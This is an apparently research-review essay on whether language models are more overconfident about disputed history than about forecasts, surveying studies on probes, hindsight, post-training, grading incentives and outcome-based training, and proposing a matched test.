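A model may not remember an event that happened before its cutoff. Li and colleagues used one dividing date for all their models, so about 480 of the 1,152 "future" questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resolved before its listed cutoff of January 2026. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than the older Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 past Kalshi events. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash also claimed to remember political and weather events, but almost all of those memories were false. A forecasting test can't detect this form of overconfidence about the past, which arises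 only when a model treats the outcome as already known.

### What probes find inside forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate whether a forecast would be right. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations, as Miao and Ungar did for trivia and mathematics. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model with extra training in forecasting. The model read related articles, then answered open questions about the news, such as who would win a post.

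The model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, but about 37% of its answers were right, so it was about 13 points overconfident. Most of the error came from its more confident answers. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. When its stated confidence was below 50%, the model was nearly calibrated.

The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The improvement was larger for two general-purpose models without this special training:

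| Model | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gave the right answer the higher figure about 76% of the time. The probe mainly put the same information on a better scale, so the result doesn't show that the model contains a hidden, accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. A correction curve like the one Dai and colleagues used might have achieved much of the same improvement without looking inside the model.

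The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, which does seem to contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Its probe separated right answers from wrong ones 78% of the time, against 69% for its stated confidence, and the advantage remained after the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. The probe for GLM-4.7-Flash initially had a similar advantage, but it was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

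Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of Eternis-Forecaster answer without writing any reasoning. On the main set of test questions, its confidence on each question was almost the same as when it reasoned (a correlation of 0.90), it gave its usual answer 67% of the time, and its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Its confidence was mostly set before it started to reason, so longer reasoning would probably do little to correct its overconfidence.

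The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On a set based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the probe for the smaller Eternis-Forecaster had a calibration error of 0.140. This was three times its error on the main test, but lower than the 0.178 for stated confidence. Questions about late Roman Dacia would be much further from the news stories the researchers used to fit the probe.

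## Comparing past and future on equal terms

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a psychology study, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which gave chatbots and people the same five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. Two tasks were forecasts, and the other three had answers that already existed.

- In the football task, the chatbots predicted National Football League games each week, using the teams' records and earlier results.
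- On the day before the 2024 Oscars, they picked the winners in nine categories with five nominees each.
- In a game like Pictionary, they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed.
- In the trivia task, they answered 22 questions on subjects such as sports, history and video games. Each asked whether a number was above or below a given value.
- In the university task, they answered 30 questions about one unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had higher grades than its men's team.

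After each task, the chatbots estimated how many answers they had got right. The table shows how overconfident these estimates were, in percentage points.

| Task | ChatGPT | Google's chatbot | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | +1 | +9 | not tested | not tested | −2 |
| Oscars | +7 | 0 | not tested | not tested | +7 |
| Sketches | +18 | +67 | not tested | not tested | +2 |
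| Trivia | +15 | +30 | −5 | +2 | −8 |
| University | +22 | +12 | +3 | +11 | +4 |

ChatGPT's results look like good evidence that models are more overconfident about settled facts than about the future. It estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right, and it got 66.4%. On the trivia, it estimated that it had answered 17.2 of the 22 questions correctly (78%), but it had answered 13.8 correctly (63%). The trivia wasn't much harder for it than the football, since its accuracy was similar and both tasks offered two possible answers.

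But "ChatGPT" refers to three different models here. GPT-3.5 made the forecasts, GPT-4 guessed the sketches, and GPT-4o answered the trivia and university questions. Google's chatbot also changed, from Bard to several versions of Gemini. No version of any chatbot did both a forecasting task and a task with settled answers, so differences between the models could explain the whole pattern. Claude made no forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident on the trivia, which counts against a general rule that models are too sure about settled facts.

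The tasks contained very little history, and none of it was contested. For example, one trivia question asked how many of the 522 baseball players who hit a home run in 2024 had hit exactly one. ChatGPT made only nine weeks of football predictions, so chance could easily have moved its result by 9 points in either direction. Each chatbot answered the same 22 trivia questions 100 times, so the result is precise for those questions but not for trivia in general.

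The timing of the estimate also mattered. Before the sketches, ChatGPT predicted that it would get 13.2 out of 20 right. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 16.1 right, but the actual score was 12.5. Its overconfidence rose from 4 to 18 percentage points during a single task, an increase as large as most of the differences between tasks.

Cash and colleagues noticed that chatbots were always at least as good as people at telling which of their own forecasts were right, but not always as good at telling which of their answers to settled questions were right. They call this pattern highly speculative because they ran the studies of settled questions after the forecasting studies. The same objection applies to comparing overconfidence about the past and the future.

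### Hard questions and easy questions

The largest number in the table, 67 points, comes from a version of Gemini that recognised about one sketch in 20 but whose confidence implied 14 in 20. A model with such low accuracy will be overconfident unless its confidence is almost as low. This is an extreme case of the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this tendency.

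Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models. Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but these figures combine question sets with opposite results. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got only 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

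These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The tester gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject.

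No one has to wait for anybody to die, because official US life tables give the right probability. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, that probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Suppose a woman is 80, the model guesses 81, and the margin is one year. If the chance of dying is 6% at age 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82 (made-up figures), the guess is right with probability

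$$0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.07 + 0.94 \times 0.93 \times 0.08 \approx 0.20$$

A model that stated 50% would be 30 points overconfident. Here are the models' average results for the narrowest and widest margins:

| Margin | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Difficulty alone changed overconfidence by 36 points. The result also shows that models can be badly overconfident when most of the uncertainty comes from chance, as with how long someone lives, so overconfidence is not limited to questions with settled answers.

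The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too little to difficulty. When questions get harder, accuracy falls a lot but confidence falls only a little, which produces overconfidence. When questions get easier, accuracy rises above confidence.

This can create a false difference between history and forecasting. Suppose a model's confidence follows the same rule on every subject:

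$$\text{confidence} = 0.45 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}$$

On a set of forecasts where the model is right 90% of the time, its confidence is $0.45 + 0.45 = 90\%$, so it isn't overconfident. On a set of history questions where it is right 60% of the time, its confidence is $0.45 + 0.30 = 75\%$, so it is 15 points overconfident. The same rule applies to both sets, so this gap comes from the difference in difficulty, though a tester could mistake it for a sign that the model is too sure about history. If the forecasts had been the harder set, the same model would have looked 15 points more overconfident about the future than about history.

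Published tests are often this unequal. The best model that Hauser and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 46% on four-choice history questions, while the models in Nel's test got 64–69% of yes-or-no forecasts right. Comparing calibration results from these two tests would reveal little about whether models are more overconfident about the past than about the future.

Difficulty raises overconfidence more in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues calculated how many points overconfidence rises when the best achievable score on LifeEval questions falls by one point. The equivalent figure in the rule above is 0.5. In their results, the figure averaged 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five models trained to reason before answering. It was almost 1 for Claude Haiku 3, which means that the model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty, and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

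If these slopes held for other subjects, a 30-point difference in accuracy would create a false overconfidence gap of about 22 points for the chat models and 5 points for the reasoning models. The reasoning models were also close to calibrated on LifeEval overall. They stated 53.5% confidence and had a 54.2% chance of being right, while the chat models stated 66.5% and had a 52.8% chance. Leading models now reason at length, so this false gap is probably smaller than it was. But 5 points could still be as large as the real gap between history and forecasts.

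### Whether people are surer of what they could know

One reason to expect a real difference is research on people, which mostly compares epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) with aleatory uncertainty (chance). *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, which seems to be an early draft of the paper by Tannenbaum and colleagues, describes several experiments on whether people give more extreme probabilities when a question feels knowable.

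In one study, 36 basketball fans gave probabilities for which of two US states was larger, which of two cities would be warmer, and which of two teams would win a playoff game. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how knowable each kind of answer was.

| Subject | Average rating for knowability | Average distance from 50% | Answers given with complete certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of states | 6.0 | 28 points | 33% |
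| Temperature | 4.0 | 24 points | 15% |
| Basketball | 3.3 | 19 points | 10% |

Another experiment, with 205 people and 12 topics, found a correlation of 0.90 between how knowable a topic seemed and how far people's probabilities were from 50%. But people may know more about the size of states than about future basketball games, in which case they should give more extreme probabilities about the states.

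To deal with this, the researchers asked different questions about the same subject. About 200 people compared pairs of US cities for rainfall, temperature or smog. Some judged which city had the higher average over the previous year, and others judged which was higher on a random day of that year. Both questions are about the past, but the result for a random day depends more on luck. On average, answers were 28 points from 50% for the yearly averages and 25 points for the random days.

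In the last experiment, 100 students played a game in which they predicted whether an X or an O would appear next. Some had instructions to look for a pattern, and others had instructions to guess. All the students then gave probabilities for which of two cities would be warmer on the following 1 July. On average, the pattern-seekers' probabilities were 20 percentage points from 50% and the guessers' were 17, although this difference could be due to chance.

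More extreme probabilities did not bring much more overconfidence:

| Condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly averages | 78.1% | 69.5% | 8.7 points |
| Random days | 75.0% | 66.9% | 8.1 points |
| After looking for a pattern | 70.2% | 65.9% | 4.2 points |
| After guessing | 67.3% | 62.4% | 4.9 points |

The last column comes from unrounded figures. Confidence was about 3 points higher in the more knowable condition of each pair, but accuracy was also 3 or 4 points higher. So if a language model gives higher probabilities about history than about elections, a tester still has to check whether the model is also right more often about history.

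An older study more clearly supports the idea that the past itself makes people overconfident. According to the same draft, Wright and Wisudha reported in 1982 that people were more overconfident about past events than about future ones, even though they were right about equally often. Because accuracy was similar, the hard-easy effect is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Hindsight in people and models

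Another complication with historical questions is that the outcome is usually known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

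Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find biased wording in the news, lists "it was inevitable" as one sign of this bias. Under its criteria, an article that reports that analysts were divided at the time does not show hindsight bias, even if it also says that one side turned out to be right.

Hindsight could affect many questions about causes. If a tester asks how likely a general European war was as of June 1914, the model's estimate could be too high because its training data records that the war happened. For the same reason, the model could give too high a probability that war would have come without Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary. Neither probability can be checked against an outcome, so no one could measure how much hindsight had inflated it.

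One response is to tell the model to forget what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 275 after them. Few other studies have asked the same models about both past and future events.

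| | Brier score, events before the cutoffs | Brier score, events after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The human scores use only predictions from each question's first two weeks, when nobody knew the answer. Judging by these scores, both groups of questions were about equally hard to forecast. The models did much better on the earlier group because they had learned the outcomes in training. On the later group, they hardly beat the score of 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

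The researchers then told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall, including 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Famous political events may be harder to set aside because so much of the training text mentions them. If so, the outbreak of the First World War would be even harder for models to set aside.

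When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which was information the instruction did not allow it to use. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, the same model estimated a rate of one signature a month and gave a probability of 67%, but no country signed that month.

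Models that reason at length were worse at ignoring known outcomes. With the instruction, the gap between past and future questions was 0.086 for three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six models. The reasoning models' written reasoning seemed to rely less on hindsight, since almost none of it mentioned anything after the date, but their probabilities still benefited from what they knew.

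A difference in difficulty probably can't explain this. Li and colleagues tested models on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, which was before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2 but after the one for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

These results mostly show how a test of overconfidence about the past can go wrong. The study reports Brier scores, not overconfidence, and all its past events were recent and had agreed outcomes. The models remembered those events, so their high confidence was largely justified. Measuring overconfidence about the past requires questions that a model can't answer from memory alone.

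### Models trained only on old text

Another way to remove hindsight is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *History LLMs*, an essay on such models, argues that no prompt can fully remove later knowledge from a model trained on modern text. The experiment on forecasting questions supports this claim.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The First World War is a future event for this model. A tester could use the same format to ask it about the causes of the Crimean War and the chance of a European war by 1920, then score the second answer against what happened.

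So far, the main measure for these models is surprise. The tester gives the model a one-sentence description of an event with its year and calculates how improbable the model finds the text, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Surprise is higher for events around and after the training cutoff in TypewriterLM and similar models, while in a modern Llama model it stays low and about the same for events from every period. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of a larger model trained on text from before 1931, reports that the model's surprise rose most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. Surprise does not measure confidence, because a sentence about a satellite may surprise a model from 1930 by its vocabulary even if the model would rate space travel as quite likely.

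These models are also weak. On a set of well-known events, the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions correctly explained and dated only 6.2% of those before its cutoff, and Talkie did so for 34.5%. Both almost never did so for later events, which suggests that their training text contains few outcomes from after their cutoffs. Some later text did get in, though. TypewriterLM gave information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because its developers had dated some journals by their first volume and so included much later volumes.

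*Chronologic* (2026) uses the Brier score to rank models on how well they represent the past. Talkie does best when the paper scores models by the probabilities they assign to possible answers. But the questions test knowledge of a period and the ability to write as people did then, and the paper doesn't compare a model's confidence about earlier events with its confidence about later ones.

A family of models with different cutoffs would be more useful. Ranke-4B, for example, has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A tester could ask an earlier and a later version the same question about 1925, which would be a forecast for the first and history for the second. The wording and the event would be the same, so only the models' knowledge would differ. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chat models built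 on the same principle for forecasting research. Nobody seems to have used either family to compare stated confidence about the past and the future. Even a clear result from such small models might not hold for the leading commercial ones.

### A matched test

A fair test would ask the same current models about future events, settled history and disputed history. Settled history is the control, because a difference between disputed history and forecasts could come from the dispute or from the events being in the past. Comparing settled history with forecasts would show the effect of the events being in the past, and comparing it with disputed history would show the effect of the dispute.

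The sets could come together as follows.

1. Choose forecasts about events well after the models' cutoffs, because the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, as Paleka and colleagues warn. Choose settled history questions that are too obscure for the models to remember easily. For disputed history, choose factual questions that a planned excavation or laboratory study should answer.
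2. Give every question the same number of possible answers. A pure guess deserves 50% confidence with two options and 25% with four, so mixing formats would distort the comparison.
3. Use the same version of each model, the same instructions, the same allowance for reasoning and the same request for a probability for each answer. Allow searching on all three sets or on none. If the models can search, limit them to sources that don't contain the outcome.
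4. Match the accuracy on settled history to the accuracy on forecasts. Try out some questions of each type first, and use the results to decide how obscure the history should be. Then run the test on fresh questions.
5. Publish the questions, the scoring rules and the planned comparison before collecting any answers.

The fresh questions in step 4 matter because, if the tester matched the sets by throwing out history questions that a model got right, the model would look more overconfident than it is, as with SimpleQA.

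Equal average accuracy isn't quite enough either. A model might remember 40 of 100 historical answers and guess the other 60, getting half of those right, for an accuracy of 70%. On the forecasts, it might have a 70% chance of being right on each question. The accuracies match, but the history set mixes very easy and very hard questions. The tester should therefore also compare results within groups of similar difficulty, such as questions that other models get right 60–80% of the time.

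It would help to identify which questions a model answers as if from memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a check for questions about companies. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown" for a company on a given date, and the researchers measure the probability it gives each word. If "up" and "down" together get close to 100%, the model is answering as if it remembers the outcome. A tester could apply the same check to history questions by offering the possible answers plus "unknown". Some models answer this way even about events they haven't learned, so it would be better to report these questions separately than to drop them.

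Suppose the test gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Settled history | 70% | 79% | +9 points |
| Disputed history, after the answers arrive | 60% | 86% | +26 points |

Asking about the past rather than the future seems to add only 1 point of overconfidence. Overconfidence is 17 points higher on disputed history than on settled history, but the disputed questions were also harder, and the tester couldn't have matched their accuracy in advance because nobody knew the answers. Suppose this model's confidence on settled questions falls by half a point for every point that accuracy falls. Then at 60% accuracy we would expect 74% confidence, which is 14 points too high. The model's stated confidence was 86%, which is 26 points too high, so the dispute accounts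 for the other 12 points.

The test would need a lot of questions. With an accuracy of 70% and 650 questions in each set, the 95% margin of error for the difference between forecasts and settled history is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{650}} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

Researchers could easily find 650 obscure but settled historical facts, but not 650 disputes that are about to end. With only 50 disputes, the margin of error for disputed history alone would be about 14 points, so the 12 extra points in the example could be due to chance. Such a test could detect only a very large effect of dispute unless researchers collected results over many years.

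For historical disputes that are unlikely to be settled soon, the tester could measure how far each model's probabilities are from those of specialists. A model can differ from specialists without being overconfident, so the tester could check how informative this gap is by also comparing the models' forecasts with those of experienced human forecasters. If the models that differ most from the forecasters also turn out to be the most overconfident about the future, a large gap between a model and historians would be better evidence of overconfidence about history.

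None of this shows whether the past tense itself makes a model more confident. A tester could give a model the same evidence twice, describing the outcome once as settled long ago but unknown to the model, and once as still to come. This would parallel the experiments in which people saw the same weather question as more or less knowable. The model must not recognise the event, or it will answer from memory both times.

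The method that Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) developed in *SocietyBench* to disguise real events could help with this comparison. They replaced every name in a timeline and shifted all the dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three separate models then tried to identify the event. If they succeeded, the researchers changed more details or rejected the event. Six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, read the disguised timelines up to a certain date and gave probabilities for what happened next.

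Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' scores for these probabilities by only 1 point out of 100 on average. This suggests that the models weren't relying much on memory even with the real names, so it's weak evidence that the disguise would work on events they know well. A test of overconfidence would also need a different score, because this one is based on the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. A model that believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average error of 0.42 if it states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%. The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the distance, and Wang and colleagues report that it ranks the models in the same order.

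The disguise would probably work best on minor events, such as a strike in a provincial town or a disputed local election. Famous crises would be much harder to disguise. An assassinated heir, an ultimatum and a chain of mobilisations would point to 1914 even if the tester changed all the names.

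## Whether training makes the past sound settled

Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then post-train this base model to be an assistant, partly by rewarding some answers over others. If models are surer about disputed history than about the future, the cause could be the text they learn from, the way companies post-train them, or the lack of outcomes that would correct their mistakes about the past. There is good evidence that post-training makes models overconfident in general, and that training on outcomes can reduce this. But nobody seems to have tested whether any of these three possible causes affects models' confidence about disputed history more than their confidence in forecasts.

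### What the training text could teach

Most people who write about the past know how things turned out, and hindsight makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. A textbook might state that the Goths forced Rome out of Dacia, while an article about next year's election is more likely to use words like "could" and "may". A model trained on both kinds of text might learn to sound firm about the past and cautious about the future. It might also learn to give a single cause for an event if most accounts do.

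Verbs can also convey certainty. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes factive verbs, which presuppose that a claim is true. Changing "believed" to "realised" in "the chancellor believed that Russia would fight" makes the sentence presuppose that Russia would fight. A historian can write "realised" because the war happened, but a journalist in July 1914 would have been guessing. Counting words like "probably" would miss this difference.

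Pretraining does discourage one kind of overconfidence. Suppose that 90% of the texts that take a side on Dacia write that Latin speakers stayed, and 10% write that they left. If the model gives "stayed" a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when $p = 0.9$. It rises to 0.47 at $p = 0.99$ because the texts that disagree add a larger penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If a base model gave its high-probability texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would lower its penalty, so training should remove the excess.

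However, this makes the model match the text, which may differ from the truth. On settled questions the difference is usually small, because most texts give the right answer. On Dacia, the 90% might only reflect how many Romanian authors have written about it. A base model could reproduce that share perfectly and still be far too sure that Latin speakers stayed.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of answers a calibrated base model invents is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This probably applies to obscure but settled history, such as the year a minor official took office. It doesn't explain overconfidence about Dacia or 1914, where the training text includes many sources that disagree.

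No published study seems to have compared how often writers hedge about the past and the future in the kind of text used to train language models. The nearest evidence is the finding that US textbooks stress different causes of the Great Depression from those that economic historians favour, and the suggestion in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that historical writing tends to give single causes, but neither measures certainty. Any difference in hedging may also be smaller than it seems, since training text includes both historians' disagreements and confident predictions by pundits and advertisers.

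A corpus study could compare writing about the same event from before and after it happened, such as newspaper articles from 1913 about a possible European war and later textbook chapters about the First World War. It could count the hedges, factive verbs and causes given in each text. Even a large difference would show only that models could have learned from such text to be surer about the past. An experiment on models would be needed to show that they did.

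### What post-training adds

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an early sign that post-training harms calibration. Two plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were correct. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, and noticeably worse afterward. The plots cover only one model, and OpenAI has changed its training methods a lot since then.

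A study from June 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, provides much better evidence. It tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU questions, using three versions of each:

- the base model
- the post-trained model with the same plain prompt as the base model
- the post-trained model with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

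Comparing the first two isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the chat format. The results below are averaged over the six models.

| | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Calibration error, probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error, probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
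| Calibration error, stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

On the first measure of confidence, post-training added 0.13 to the calibration error and the chat template added another 0.03. The models became slightly more accurate, so harder questions can't explain the change. The effect was largest for Gemma 3 4B, whose error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Its chat version got 58% of the questions right, so its error could reach 0.42 only if it assigned almost full confidence to nearly every answer.

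The last row complicates the usual claim that base models are well calibrated. The base models had an average error of 0.39 when they had to state a percentage for each option, including the wrong ones. Their stated confidence was therefore already poorly calibrated before post-training made it worse. Base models may copy the way people write percentages, or they may not follow the request well.

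The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own than in the same answer from the user. The gap averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. The gaps also appeared on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, though most were smaller.

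The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so the models hadn't necessarily chosen these answers, and the effect comes from where the answer appears. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in the assistant's message as one it must have had good reason to give. This is plausible but hard to check. The experiment used only post-trained models, so it doesn't show that post-training created the tendency.

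These results are strong evidence that post-training causes overconfidence, at least in these six models, but they provide no evidence that it affects history more than other subjects. MMLU includes history, but the study doesn't report it separately, and all the questions have agreed answers. If post-training increases overconfidence equally in every subject, it can't explain a difference between the past and the future.

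Training could raise a model's confidence more for history than for forecasts because of how people rate its answers. Companies often train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then use it to train the assistant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. Raters who aren't historians can't easily check an explanation of why Rome left Dacia, so they may rely more on how confident it sounds. They can't check a forecast either, but they may expect "probably" in a forecast and find it evasive in an account of the past. Nobody seems to have measured whether raters penalize hedging more in answers about history than in forecasts.

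### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to compare models also encourage unjustified confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, however little the model knows. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

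They propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points, and a model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is above 75%, so a model that is less sure should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment with four leading models on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results scored first by accuracy and then with one point off for each error.

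| Model | Accuracy, usual answers | Accuracy, with the check | Score with penalty, usual answers | Score with penalty, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With the check, every model scored lower on accuracy but higher when errors were penalized. A company that compared the two versions by accuracy would choose the one without the check, which guesses more.

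The experiment also measured overconfidence without asking for a percentage. The researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for an error. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, all four models then scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. If $r$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $w$ the share it gets wrong, a negative score means

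$$r - 3w < 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{r}{r+w} < 75\%$$

The rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, but the models were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they chose to answer. All four also scored below zero when abstaining earned 90%. They answered too often, perhaps because they misjudged their chances or failed to apply the rule. Some of these questions are about history, such as the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

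This argument explains guessing better than it explains stated confidence. An accuracy test gives "Paris, and I'm 40% sure" the same score as "Paris, and I'm certain", so it neither rewards nor penalizes stating higher confidence.

Two training experiments suggest that rewarding accuracy alone does not correct a model's confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics and rewarded only right answers. On a set of very hard problems, its accuracy rose from 29% to 36% and its calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.56. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 92% both before and after training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to make forecasts and also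 rewarded only right answers. Its probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time.

Grading by accuracy therefore seems to explain why overconfidence persists better than it explains where overconfidence comes from. It also gives little reason to expect a difference in overconfidence between disputed history and forecasts. Test writers usually leave out disputed questions because such questions have no answer to mark against, so a habit of guessing would have to carry over from settled questions, and it could carry over to forecasts just as easily.

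### Outcomes as training labels

A company can use outcomes to reward a model for giving good probabilities in its forecasts. If the event has already happened, but after the model's knowledge cutoff, the company doesn't have to wait for the outcome. It can rarely train a model this way on historical disputes, because most of them don't get resolved.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) show how this training works. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such training data. They built 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles and gave Qwen3-32B only information published before each question's cutoff. The model wrote four forecasts per question. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and training made the reasoning behind the higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

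This reward penalizes exaggerated confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% receives an average reward of −0.61, while a forecast of 99% receives −1.39, because it loses 4.6 points whenever the event doesn't happen.

On 293 later questions from Metaculus, the training cut the model's calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median didn't improve calibration. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger, had a calibration error of 0.191. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the outcomes, not from averaging out noise or the model's size.

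In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it search for its own evidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of the four commercial models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Even so, the result shows that a model can become better calibrated without becoming a useful forecaster.

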